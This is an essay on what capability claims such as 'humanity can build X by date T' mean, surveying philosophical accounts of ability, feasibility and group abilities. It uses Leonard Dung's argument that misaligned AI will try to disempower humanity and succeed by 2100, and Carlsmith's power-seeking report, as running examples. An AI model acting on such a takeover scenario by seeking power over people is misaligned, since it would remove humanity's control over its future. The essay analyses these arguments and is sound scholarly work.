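# What it means to say that humanity can build a technology

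## What it means to say that humanity can build something

A capability claim is a statement of the form "humanity can build X by date T". People make such claims about fusion power plants, settlements on Mars and AI systems more capable than any person, and forecasts, warnings and policies often rely on them. These claims are less clear than they seem, because humanity has no government and never decides as a whole to build anything. In 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung gave an explicit account of what such a claim means as part of an argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The first premise of the argument is "By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity." Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. This includes extinction, as well as a world in which AI systems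 determine how humans live, much as humans now determine how chimpanzees live.

The word "capable" occurs twice in that premise. Applied to the AI, it has an ordinary meaning, which is that the AI would succeed if it tried. Dung's comparison is with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is capable of beating Dung at chess even though he might lose on purpose. In a less demanding sense, a player is capable of winning if an attempt would have a non-negligible chance of success. Dung sets this sense aside because he wants to conclude that AI will disempower humanity, and a premise about slim chances could not support that conclusion. The more demanding sense rests on what philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability, which says that an agent can do something if it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have known of counterexamples to this analysis for decades.

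The same formula is hard to apply to humanity, which Dung calls an abstract entity. Carlsen can try to win a game, but humanity does not try to do anything in the ordinary sense. Dung therefore replaces humanity's trying with the efforts of "key actors", such as states, companies and individuals. Humanity can build a technology by a given date if the technology would exist by then, provided that key actors put enough effort into building it and sufficiently little into stopping it.

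The clause about stopping has no counterpart in the chess case, because someone trying to win a game is not usually also trying to lose it. Among eight billion people, some can fund a technology while others lobby, legislate or campaign against it, so a definition has to address both. Effort also counts whatever its aim. Dung thinks that no company has to aim specifically at building "AI that can disempower humanity"; a company that wants the most powerful AI it can sell is already contributing.

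### The step from "can" to "will"

Dung's whole argument runs as follows, in slightly simplified form:

1. By 2100, humanity can build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity can build such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version, meaning one that does not try to do what its designers want.
4. If someone builds a misaligned version, some such AI will try to disempower humanity.
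5. If such AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The argument concludes that humanity will lose control of its future by 2100. Only the first premise is a direct claim about how things stand. The other four are conditionals, so without the first they establish only what would follow from what. Dung invites readers to assign probabilities to the premises, since the probability that all five are true is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. A reader who gives the first premise 0.8, and each later one 0.8 assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 0.33. Halving only the first probability would halve that result.

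Given the definition, the second premise moves the argument from "can" to "will" by adding that key actors will in fact put enough effort into building such AI and too little into stopping it. Dung supports this with commercial and military incentives and with the number of actors who would eventually be able to build it. A critic who expects an effective worldwide ban can therefore accept the first premise and reject the second, while a critic who thinks that no amount of work would produce such AI this century rejects the first. The fifth premise would be true by definition if it did not include a date, because an AI that is capable in Dung's sense succeeds if it tries.

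*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a closely related argument that also separates ability from motive. The first of its six premises is that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), by the philosopher Thorstad, restates these premises under the labels "Possibility" and "Incentives" and cites Dung's argument as a related version. Both works discuss the capability premise only briefly and leave its meaning largely to the reader. Carlsmith promises only a few words about it, and Thorstad mentions technological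 doubts about "Possibility" as one way to resist the argument before attacking the claim that AI would seek power.

### Four things a capability claim is not

To take a less contentious example, suppose someone says that by 2040 humanity can build a household washing machine that runs for fifty years without repair.

The claim that humanity can build a machine is stronger than the claim that the machine is physically possible. A machine might break no law of nature and yet need a seal material that nobody would discover by 2040 however hard they looked. Philosophers make the same point about individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), there are many acts that an agent is unable to perform even though it is possible for the agent to perform them. For humanity to be able to build a machine, people must be able to develop it starting from the knowledge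 they have, with the labour and time available to them.

The claim that humanity can build the machine can be true even if almost certainly no one will make it. Manufacturers, for example, may earn more from selling a replacement every ten years.

Surveys of experts need to separate whether a technology can be built from whether it will be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers about future machine abilities. For individual tasks, the survey defined "feasible" as something that one of the best-resourced labs could do in less than a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. Broader questions added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but this may not have worked. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task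 better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, which sounds like much the same thing, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, but one explanation they suggest is that some respondents took the second question to be about adoption. If so, part of the 69-year gap reflects the difference between when jobs could be automated and when respondents expected them to be.

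Being able to build something is different from planning to build it. Humanity may be able to make a washing machine that lasts fifty years even if nobody plans to, and a firm that does plan to may fail. Plans are relevant as evidence about effort. They also need not mention the feature an observer cares about. For example, a firm could plan a quiet, low-vibration motor and end up with a machine that lasts fifty years.

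Finally, being able to build something is different from being permitted to. If a government banned the sale of the durable design because it exceeded limits on water use, engineers could still build it. No law forbids a washing machine that runs without energy, but nobody can build one. Laws do affect whether the durable machine will appear. Enforcing a ban counts as prevention effort, which a capability claim of Dung's kind assumes stays low.

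### Knowing how, and being able to now

"Can" is also ambiguous when applied to a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet or ball. In one sense she can serve, because she still knows how, and in another she can't. Philosophers say that she has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which a person has when nothing prevents her from acting, as when the player is at the service line with a racquet and ball.

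A person can also have the opportunity to do something without having the ability. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) discusses the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" sometimes means that a person has the ability, sometimes only that he has the opportunity, and sometimes both. A British citizen "is able to apply" for a British passport, in the sense of having the opportunity, even if he could never fill in the form correctly. Similarly, a country with money, ore and electricity may have the opportunity to make a technology that none of its engineers understands.

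Knowing how to do something also differs from having the general ability to do it. A retired ski instructor who can no longer physically ski may still know how to ski and be able to teach others. An industry may similarly keep the drawings for a machine after losing the factories, suppliers and skilled workers needed to build it. Someone who then says that humanity "can" build the machine may mean only that the knowledge exists.

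Kittle adds that general abilities differ in breadth. Marvin, an imaginary memory artist, can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, while Margot can do it to any music. Both have a general ability, and both keep it when no music is playing, but Margot can use hers in far more circumstances. Similarly, humanity might be able to build one technology only under something like wartime mobilisation and another under almost any economy. Saying only that humanity "can" build each of them leaves out this difference.

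For Dung's claim about 2100 to be true, the definition requires that AI that could disempower humanity would exist by then if key actors made the effort, including the research. The cyclist example doesn't fit this claim well. When Dung wrote, nobody had the specific ability to build such AI, and nobody was in the position of the injured cyclist, who learned long ago and only has to wait. The claim is closer to saying that a beginner can play a difficult piano piece within ten years, which may be true even though she cannot yet read music.

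### What kind of group humanity is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities as belonging to agents. A glass is disposed to break when struck, but it has no abilities because it isn't an agent. This makes it awkward to say that humanity has an ability, and how awkward depends on what sort of group humanity is.

Some groups are agents. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins adopts the philosopher Carol Rovane's account, on which a group agent exists when there is a group-level commitment to rational unity, which means forming beliefs and preferences that fit together. A company usually has this commitment. If its sales department promises a machine that its factory cannot make, someone is responsible for resolving the contradiction.

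The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example of how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Three colleagues at an airport must decide whether to take the train into town. They agree to take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on exactly one count, a different one for each person, so each would personally refuse. Yet two of the three vote yes on every count. If they have committed to following those votes, the group takes a train that no member would have chosen. The philosopher Philip Pettit takes cases like this as evidence that some groups have minds of their own. One reply is that the members' own intentions to keep the group consistent fully explain these cases, without a group mind. In both accounts, the group has a procedure and its members follow it.

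Humanity has no such procedure. Collins classes it as a non-agentive group, meaning that its members are agents but the group itself is not. Carbon emitters and participants in the global economy are other examples. Such groups still bring things about. Buyers and sellers, for instance, standardise the price of milk without any of them deciding what it should be. Collins argues that this can be enough for a group to have an ability, though the point is disputed.

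People can also act together without forming a group agent. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered about a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and then a dance troupe whose members make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. The dancers perform a joint action because each of them aims at something they are doing together, while the people escaping the rain have no such shared aim. Humanity's work on a technology as large as AI looks, on the whole, more like the run for shelter. Chip designers, power companies, investors and research laboratories mostly pursue their own business, and the technology results from their separate efforts. But many smaller groups within humanity do act jointly, and many of the key actors in Dung's definition are group agents, so it makes literal sense to ask how hard those actors are trying, even if it makes no sense to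 ask this of humanity.

### The blanks in a usable claim

People can check or dispute a capability claim only if it specifies six things: the outcome, what "can" means, who has the ability, the effort to build the technology, the effort to prevent it, and the date with its probability. The three formulations above specify these quite differently.

| Blank | Dung's first premise | Carlsmith's first premise | "Feasible" in the task questions of Grace and colleagues |
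|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity | AI with advanced capability, planning and an understanding of power | Each of 39 separate tasks |
| Meaning of "can" | Would succeed if it tried | Possible and financially feasible | Could do it if it chose to |
| Whose ability | Humanity's, through key actors | Not stated | One of the best-resourced labs |
| Building effort | "Sufficiently high" | An affordable amount | Less than a year of that lab's work |
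| Prevention effort | "Sufficiently low" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date and probability | 2100; readers supply the probability | 2070; a rough subjective probability | Three pairs of year and probability from each respondent |

Dung's is the only one of the three that mentions prevention. Its weakness is the word "sufficiently", because someone has to specify how much effort that means. If it means whatever effort would succeed, then humanity can build anything that some effort, however large, would produce, and the claim tells us very little.

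A complete claim about the washing machine might give an 80% chance that a household machine able to run for fifty years without repair would exist by 2040, if the world's appliance makers spent a tenth of their research budgets on it from now on and nobody spent anything on stopping them. The figures are invented, but an engineer who disagrees with the claim can say which of them she would change.

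## Choosing a meaning for "can"

An engineer who doubts the claim about the washing machine can dispute its figures, but she also needs to know what the speaker means by "can". Dung's definition rests on the conditional analysis. David Hume gave a version of it in 1748, when he described liberty as a power of acting or not acting as the will determines, so that a person may stay still or move, whichever they choose. G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "I could have done otherwise" often means "I would have, if I had chosen to". Both were writing about free will and whether people could have acted differently in a world where everything has a cause.

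A simpler alternative to the conditional analysis is that a person can do whatever her circumstances and make-up leave possible. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, compares the two using the example of Susie, a clumsy five-year-old about to throw a dart. Nothing about Susie or the board rules out a bullseye, so on the simpler view it is plainly true that she can hit one on this throw, but few people would say that. The conditional analysis turns the claim into "if Susie tries to hit the bullseye, she will", which sounds about as doubtful as the original.

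Political philosophers came to the analysis by asking what anyone can reasonably demand. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) defend the principle that people ought to do only what is feasible for them, and propose that an action is feasible if it has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". An action can therefore be possible without being feasible. No law of logic or nature prevents someone who knows no medicine from successfully performing a delicate brain operation, but they would probably fail if they tried. An action can also be feasible but unlikely. A lazy father may almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter's hockey game, yet going is feasible for him because he would succeed if he tried.

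They apply this only to particular agents. Their examples include Wal-Mart and the Australian government, but not humanity. They also note that people who say "we ought to" often mean some particular "they", and want to rule out such shifts. Someone who says "humanity can build it" can easily make the same shift, and may be thinking of three or four laboratories.

### How likely success has to be

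Dung's version is the strictest, since it requires that success be certain given the effort. Brennan and Southwood require only a reasonable probability of success and give no number. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, uses a working threshold of 50%, though she is open to a higher or lower one. The weakest reading, which Dung mentions and sets aside, requires only a non-negligible chance of success.

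Suppose that the fifty-year washing machine depends on one unsolved problem, a door seal that does not perish. The appliance makers put a tenth of their research budgets into it and nobody gets in their way. Sixty of every hundred programmes like this one would find a suitable rubber by 2040. Whether humanity can build the machine by then depends on what "can" means. If it means that success is certain given the effort, humanity cannot. On Stemplowska's figure it can, as it can on the weakest reading. Brennan and Southwood's definition leaves room for argument about whether 60% is reasonable. If only twenty programmes in a hundred would succeed, the claim would be true on the weakest reading and false on Stemplowska's, even if everyone agreed about the chances of finding the rubber.

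Taken literally, Dung's reading requires certainty, which is too much to ask. Even Magnus Carlsen might fall ill during a game against Dung, and no research programme is certain to succeed. The reading becomes usable once readers attach a probability to the whole claim, as Dung invites them to do. An engineer could then say that she is 60% confident that the machine would exist given the effort. A colleague who uses Stemplowska's threshold may believe exactly the same things about the seal, but he makes the probability part of what "can" means, while she uses it to state her confidence in the claim.

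In 2012, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, took another way around the problem by using two tests. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes both in full. The binary test gives a yes or a no: it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome by some action, in a given context, only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint. The scalar test compares. It is more feasible for agent X to bring about outcome O₁ than for agent Y to bring about O₂ when

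P(O₁ | X tries) > P(O₂ | Y tries),

where both probabilities take the soft constraints into account.

Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints make an outcome logically, conceptually, metaphysically or physically impossible, which is why nobody can now prevent the Second World War. Soft constraints, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, make success less likely but can change. Both kinds of judgment also depend on the date. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today, but may be able to after some years of study.

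The binary test excludes very little. As Silva says, in many contexts it amounts to asking whether the outcome is possible, so the surgeon without medical knowledge passes, and presumably so does a spacecraft in 1910. Hamlin would call space flight in 1910 absolutely feasible but infeasible relative to what people then knew. The scalar test captures the difference, but it only ranks options, so it could rank a fusion plant as more feasible than a city on Mars without settling whether humanity can build either. Silva defends the tests against most of their critics but agrees that they also need an analysis of ability.

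The philosopher David Wiens objects that resources are finite, so two outcomes may each be achievable even though both together are not. Silva replies that one can assess each outcome alone and consider combinations later, just as a cook can judge whether she can bake a chocolate cake without asking whether she could also make every other dish she likes. That seems right, as long as nobody concludes that outcomes achievable separately are also achievable together. Humanity may be able to build the plant and able to build the city without having enough engineers to build both.

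The other point is that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat other people's motivation as a soft constraint on feasibility, but not the agent's own. Public hostility therefore makes a policy less feasible for a government. But when the agent is all of humanity, there are no other people, so nobody's reluctance makes a technology less feasible.

### When trying is the obstacle

All these definitions assume that the agent tries. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a person who is offered a bowl of small red candies but has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would easily take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. The conditional analysis implies that he can take a candy, yet it seems that he can't.

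Southwood gives a similar case in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*. Alarice is a concert pianist who plays the hardest pieces with ease but is psychologically incapable of deciding to play "Chopsticks", which she associates with something terrible that happened to her as a child. Stemplowska's own, more ordinary example is that an exhausted person may become unable to will herself to stay awake, even before she falls asleep. These cases suggest that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith are wrong to hold that people can always try.

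In other cases the agent can try, but trying changes the situation. Philosophers call something a "fink" if it gives or removes an ability just when the ability is tested. If a pianist has an implant that will erase her skill as soon as she tries to play, she still has the skill while she sits reading, but it is false that she would play if she tried. An implant that would instantly teach a beginner to play causes the opposite error, because it is true that he would play if he tried, even though he doesn't have the skill yet. A "mask" leaves the ability in place but interferes with its exercise. Mandelkern's example of David fits this description. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will pay attention to his breathing and it will stop being normal.

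Research programmes can have finks too. Suppose that a state would close any laboratory that made a serious start on some weapon. On the plain conditional analysis, nobody can build the weapon, because every attempt would lead the state to stop it. On Dung's definition, humanity may well be able to build it, because the definition assumes that key actors put little effort into prevention. There is also an opposite kind of fink, where trying creates the ability, as when a large programme trains the people it needs. This is less of a problem for a claim about a distant date, because the training is part of how humanity would come to build the thing by 2040 or 2100.

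Mandelkern also describes a lift in a three-storey building where the wires for the second and third floors are crossed. Susie, who is in the lift, doesn't know this. If she tries to go to the second floor, she will arrive at the third. Yet she can get to the second floor, because she will arrive there if she tries to go to the third. Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan had earlier proposed a revised definition for such cases, on which a person can do something if there is some action available to her such that she would do the thing if she tried that action. This also covers the example of David, who will breathe normally if he tries to play the piano for a few minutes. Dung's definition mentions only effort devoted to building the AI in question, but the revised definition of "can" gives a reason to count a company that would build such AI while aiming at something else.

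### Everyone touches their nose

Stemplowska's main objection is that the conditional analysis overrates the feasibility of some group actions. If everyone on Earth who is able to touch their own nose tried to do so next Tuesday, nearly all would succeed, so on this analysis it is highly feasible for them all to do it. It is even more feasible than a football team's plan to score a goal, which may fail through lack of skill or luck although every player tries. Similarly, if anyone who tries to think of a bat succeeds, then three billion people thinking of a bat is as feasible as three people doing it. A government that chose its policies this way would try to secure world peace by having everyone treat each other with kindness, and would reject reform of the UN's peacekeeping force as less feasible.

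One might object that "everyone" is not an agent and so cannot try. Stemplowska answers that the action can be redescribed as one by agent 1, agent 2 and so on up to agent 3 billion, each of whom can certainly try.

If each of three billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failing despite trying, the chance that all of them would succeed would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(3×10⁹), or about 5%, which weakens the example. But the objection still holds if only 99% of them need to succeed. Success is then almost certain if they all try, yet it is still odd to say that humanity can do this by next Tuesday. Technologies are more like this second version, since no machine needs the help of every living person.

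According to Stemplowska, the nose case is odd because nobody can say what getting everyone to try would involve. In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, a professor who wants to dance like a chicken in front of her students only has to decide to. Three billion people have no way to decide anything together, and most of them would never hear that they were supposed to act on Tuesday.

She first revises the account for a single agent who cannot try. Instead of supposing that the agent tries, she asks whether some incentive would make the agent try, and whether the agent would then be likely to succeed. Any conceivable incentive counts, even one that nobody could offer, such as immortality. A woman who avoids spiders but would approach one to make her child happy is therefore able to approach spiders, and is just unwilling on an ordinary day. Someone close to death from exhaustion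 is unable to stay awake if no incentive would make them do it.

Stemplowska supports such a generous test with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between difficulty and cost. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult, but not costly to someone who likes the friend. Kissing a frog is easy but, for most people, costly. On her account, feasibility depends only on difficulty. If it also depended on cost, people could make an action less feasible by disliking it more, and the professor who hates the idea of the chicken dance would count as unable to do it.

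The incentive test then needs two corrections. First, even if no reward would lead a decent person to commit murder, this doesn't show that she is incapable of it. So Stemplowska adds that a person who refuses only because she thinks an action wrong still counts as able, provided that some incentive would move her if she did not think so. Second, incentives can be unreliable. If £1,000 gets someone to work an extra hour nine times out of ten, it would be strange to call the extra hour infeasible because the incentive fails the tenth time. It is enough that the agent would probably respond and succeed.

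This does not yet deal with the example of the noses, because a reward would get three billion people to touch their noses on Tuesday. But they would also learn from the offer what to do and when. Stemplowska therefore requires that the agent's knowledge of how to perform the action not come from the offer. She gives the example of a prisoner who could escape by pressing a certain stone that he would never otherwise touch. He would escape if someone offered him a fortune for pressing it, but escape is not feasible for him until someone tells him about the stone.

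For a group, there must be a set of incentives, one for each person, with which they would all probably try and would probably succeed together. People must not learn from these incentives how to do the whole thing or that their own part is needed, but nobody has to see the whole picture. Stemplowska thinks ending child prostitution may be feasible, although very unlikely, because customers, police and child protection workers may each know what they would have to do. The nose-touching example fails this test, at least for next Tuesday.

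Building a technology passes this test more easily than one might expect from the nose case. A machinist who gets an order for a valve learns that someone needs it, and she does not have to know that it is for a fusion plant. People routinely learn their parts from orders, wages and job advertisements. A technology that requires a discovery can also pass, because people can have the ability to find out what they do not yet know. If a large prize would lead chemists to discover a lasting seal, their knowledge would come from research. But if the only prize that worked were one whose rules stated the formula, the knowledge would come from the offer, and the seal would not be feasible.

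### A thousand buttons

To show why knowledge matters, Stemplowska imagines two people in separate rooms, each facing a row of 1,000 numbered buttons. Pressing buttons with the same number would save a third person's life, but the two cannot communicate. She thinks that saving the life is not feasible for them, and that it would be wrong to require it.

With 1,000 buttons each, two people have a 0.1% chance of pressing matching buttons if at least one of them presses at random. A conditional analysis with a threshold therefore also implies that the pair cannot save the life, so the case counts against treating everything possible as feasible but not against that analysis. With two buttons each, the chance rises to 50%, and Stemplowska allows that this might be enough control for the rescue to count as feasible.

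The numbers on the buttons also offer some help. Suppose each person looks for a button the other might also choose, and so has an 80% chance of pressing button 1 and otherwise presses one of the rest at random. The chance of a match is then just over 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which makes the rescue feasible on Stemplowska's working figure without any communication between the rooms. People who have never met can sometimes coordinate because one option stands out to all of them, but neither next Tuesday nor noses would stand out in this way to three billion people.

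The case also shows why the rule about knowledge is needed. Offering each person a million pounds to press button 417 would save the life almost every time, but mainly because they would then know which button to press.

### Lack of will, lack of knowledge, or lack of ability

Defenders of the simpler analysis could reply that the nose case shows a lack of will, not an inability. Each person can touch a nose, and together they can touch all the noses, but they won't because they don't want to. On this view, people who find the conditional verdict absurd have confused "humanity can't" with "humanity won't", the same confusion that the lazy father example illustrates.

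The reply works well for people who have heard of the plan and were indifferent, but it is less convincing for the majority, who have not heard of it. A farmer who knows nothing about the plan for next Tuesday has not declined to take part, and he may be quite willing. One could stretch "lack of will" to include never having had occasion to form an intention, but the phrase would then cover both the unwilling, who need to be persuaded, and the uninformed, who first need to be told about the plan.

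Southwood also criticises the repaired account. Stemplowska counts Alarice's horror of "Chopsticks" as a limit on what she can do, but does not count a pacifist's conviction as a limit on what he can do. Southwood doubts that anyone can draw this line between emotions and moral beliefs without first deciding which actions are worth deliberating about. He thinks the purpose of talk about feasibility is to sort the actions that are fit objects of a decision from those that are not. Playing "Chopsticks" is not a fit object for Alarice, because no decision of hers could lead to it. Hitting a bullseye a hundred times in a row while blindfolded is not a fit object for anybody. Nor can a group decide on an action when it has no means of making a decision. He adds that the required probability of success may vary with the context and with what is at stake. These objections leave Stemplowska's verdicts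 mostly intact, but they make the 50% figure look like a convenience, which is how she presents it. In *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020) Stemplowska continues to defend a test based on incentives, arguing that Estlund's conditional account counts too many actions as feasible.

Mandelkern's defence of the conditional approach starts from how people assign probabilities to statements about ability. Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, so it is natural to say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock. If being able required a good chance of success, or control over the result, the answer would be zero, since everyone knows she has neither. Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, and there is a 20% chance that her coach will send her on to take one. The chance that she will score is 2%, but the chance that she *can* score is 10%, which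 is the probability that she scores if she tries. Mandelkern argues that this pattern supports some form of conditional analysis, though not the simplest form, which the examples of the lift and David's breathing refute.

The argument needs a suitable account of "if". Some theories treat a conditional as a kind of guarantee, so they count "if someone flips the coin, it will land heads" as false of a fair coin. Mandelkern rejects these theories because people give that sentence a probability of one half. On Mandelkern's approach, the engineer's way of talking about the washing machine is acceptable. If sixty programmes in a hundred would find the seal, "humanity can build it by 2040" has a probability of 60%, rather than being false because success isn't guaranteed.

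These judgments are Mandelkern's own, backed by informal polling, and they concern single people doing one thing at a particular time. Southwood thinks that such intuitions about words vary too much to settle what feasibility is. The two also disagree about luck. Mandelkern thinks Susie was able to hit the bullseye if she tried and did hit it, however wild the throw, while Southwood thinks a fluke shows nothing about what was feasible. They may both be right if "able" and "feasible" mean different things. Neither view makes the nose-touching less strange, because Mandelkern's examples do not include a crowd with no way of organising itself.

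Mandelkern's discussion of the repaired analysis does, however, shed light on Stemplowska's rule about knowledge. Jim faces ten buttons, one of which turns on an autopilot, and he doesn't know which. One can say that there is a 10% chance that he can turn it on. One can also say that he certainly can, because there is a button, number seven as it happens, such that if he presses it the autopilot comes on. Everything depends on whether the available action is "press a button" or "press button seven". (The analysis also predicts in-between answers, such as 50% if the buttons come in pairs, and nobody seems to hear those. Mandelkern counts this as a real challenge.)

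Claims about technology have the same ambiguity. Suppose one of a thousand candidate rubbers would last fifty years. In one sense, humanity can certainly make the seal today by mixing that rubber. In the sense that matters to an appliance maker, the chance of success depends on how many of the thousand her chemists can test by 2040. Stemplowska's rule excludes the first sense because it doesn't allow us to assume knowledge that people lack.

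### Forecasts and demands for action

Forecasters do best to use Dung's conditional and attach a probability to it. If the fifty-year machine has a 60% chance of existing given the effort, and there is a 30% chance that its makers will make the effort, then the chance of both the effort and the machine is 18%, by the same calculation that gave Ginger 2%. If "can" instead meant that the probability passed a threshold, such as 50%, forecasters couldn't do this calculation, because "can" would cover both 51% and 99%. A threshold would also weaken Dung's argument, because someone could be sure that humanity can build dangerous AI, and sure that key actors will make the effort, while thinking the chance that the AI will appear is barely more than 50%.

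The candy and nose examples pose little problem for a forecast of this kind. Suppose that some necessary actor could never bring itself to try, or that the people involved could never find one another. The forecaster will still say that the technology would exist given the effort, but she will give the effort a probability near zero. She goes wrong only if she forgets to estimate that probability.

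Someone who says that the appliance makers ought to build the machine must also assume that they could bring themselves to try and could find out what each of them has to do, as Stemplowska's conditions require. Such a demand needs a threshold for the probability of success, and Southwood's suggestion that the threshold should vary with the stakes seems right. A 20% chance of a lasting door seal is a weak reason to spend a tenth of an industry's research budget, but the same chance of a vaccine during a deadly epidemic would be a very strong one.

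## Deciding whether humanity can have abilities

Humanity has no way of making decisions, so it is unclear who has the ability when someone says that humanity can build a fifty-year washing machine. Collins thinks that humanity itself has it, although humanity is not an agent. In *Joint Abilities*, Albertzart (2025) argues that only agents have abilities, and that people who talk about what "we" can do often mean something weaker.

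They start from much the same view of what an ability is, on which a disposition isn't always an ability, even when an agent has it. Someone who knows English can't help understanding an English sentence but can usually choose whether to speak one, so only speaking is an ability in the strict sense. Philosophers often add that each ability belongs to exactly one agent, but Collins rejects this. She borrows an example from the philosopher Barbara Vetter: if Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, together they can play a duet, even if they have never met.

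### Why a crowd might have an ability

Collins applies the same idea to a mob that storms the US Capitol. The mob has no plan and its members have various motives. Jacob and Joe can each do their part, but storming the building requires many people to act at about the same time, and neither man can make the other do so. The mob's ability therefore does not follow from a list of what each member could do alone. Similarly, a shopper can help to standardise the price of milk only by buying it while somebody else is selling it.

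The group's ability can also stay the same when its members' abilities change. Humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable, and this remains true if one person can no longer afford to fly and another acquires the means to cut down trees. This seems to be her best reason for applying the idea to technology. A fusion programme can lose an engineer or a supplier and find another, and it would be tedious to redescribe what humanity can do every time this happens.

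Her remaining reason is that group abilities improve explanations. She thinks we give a more unified explanation of the standard price of milk by saying that market participants together were able to produce it than by listing each shopper's greed and habits. This reason is less convincing. An economist would say that a dairy loses customers if it charges more than its neighbours, which explains the price through relations between people without mentioning an ability. Adding that the participants were able to standardise the price seems to tell us only that they did it, and not by accident. Collins claims only that her reasons together give fairly weighty support to group abilities.

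Collins applies the word "ability" only to agents and groups of agents, so the mob can have an ability but the volcano Krakatoa can't, although a sceptic might say that Krakatoa is "able" to erupt in the same sense. Her reason is that we care whether a passage through a forest exists because the plants grew that way or because thousands of people gradually cleared it by walking the same route over the years. We care even though no walker could have cleared it alone and nobody organised the walkers. She doesn't count everything such groups do as an ability. When she and her mother are close together, they can't choose not to hear each other, so hearing each other isn't an ability of theirs. Making eye contact is, because either of them can close her eyes.

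### A pattern that would secure the outcome

Collins proposes that a non-agentive group can produce an outcome if and only if each member can behave in ways that belong to some pattern across the group, and this pattern will robustly secure the outcome. A pattern robustly secures an outcome if it brings the outcome about in most nearby possible situations, and not by luck. The mob meets this definition because its members can push, climb and follow one another in, and they would probably get inside even if a few went home. The buyers and sellers of milk also meet it, even though they need not think about the market at all.

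Fifty philosophers playing darts one evening at a conference do not have the ability to bring it about that they all hit the bull's eye. Each can throw towards it, but in most of the ways the evening could go, at least one would miss. Even if each hit it nine times out of ten, the chance of all fifty succeeding would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and Collins would call it a fluke if they did.

She takes the case from *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"* (Southwood and Wiens 2016), which argues that something can happen by fluke without having been feasible. If a chemist found the fifty-year door seal by spilling one jar into another, this would not show that the industry could have found it that year by trying. The paper uses this point against a popular argument that, because the abolition of slavery and votes for women once seemed infeasible and yet happened, what seems infeasible now may also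 turn out to be feasible.

Whether a group has an ability also depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Collins says that in early 1989 no group had the ability to bring about the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, because no pattern of behaviour would have reliably produced that date. A group probably did have the ability to bring about the fall of the Wall with no date specified. For the same reason, it is easier for humanity to count as able to build a technology "by 2040" than "in March 2040". On Collins's account, group abilities also come in degrees. The East Germans of 1989 were more able to bring down the Wall than those of 1969 if their actions would have succeeded in a wider range of circumstances. She sets no numerical threshold for having an ability, and expects the cut-off to vary with what is at stake.

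The definition leaves open how to describe a member's part, a weakness that these examples don't reveal. Collins describes each philosopher's part as throwing towards the bull's eye. But in Stemplowska's case of the thousand buttons, the pair are able to save the life if each person's part is described as pressing button 417, but not if it is described as pressing some button or other.

Without some restriction, Collins's definition makes it too easy for a capability claim to be true. One could repair it by counting only what members can do on purpose, under a description that they understand. A chemist who can test rubbers on purpose can't yet mix "the one that lasts" on purpose. Collins probably wouldn't object to all the consequences of leaving her definition unrestricted, since she accepts that humanity can bring about universal nose-touching next Tuesday and merely lacks the will.

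### Four other definitions

Other philosophers have defined group abilities more narrowly, usually because they wanted to know what groups ought to do. Felix Pinkert and Anne Schwenkenbecher each proposed conditions under which agents who do not form an organised group have an ability together. *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) extended the conditional analysis to unorganised groups, and *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (Lawford-Smith 2012) started from the abilities of individual members.

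| Definition | A group can bring about an outcome if | Collins's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pinkert | Exactly one pattern of actions stands out, and each relevant member believes that her part in it is needed | Often many patterns would do, and members may have no beliefs about their parts |
| Schwenkenbecher | The members' acts are compatible and would together produce it, and the members could in principle combine them intentionally | Some outcomes occur only if people don't combine their acts intentionally |
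| Aas | The group would succeed, or would be likely to, if it tried | Groups use some abilities without trying, and finks and masks cause trouble |
| Lawford-Smith | The members' abilities to do the parts add up to it | None made directly, but her mob example shows that the parts also have to fit together |

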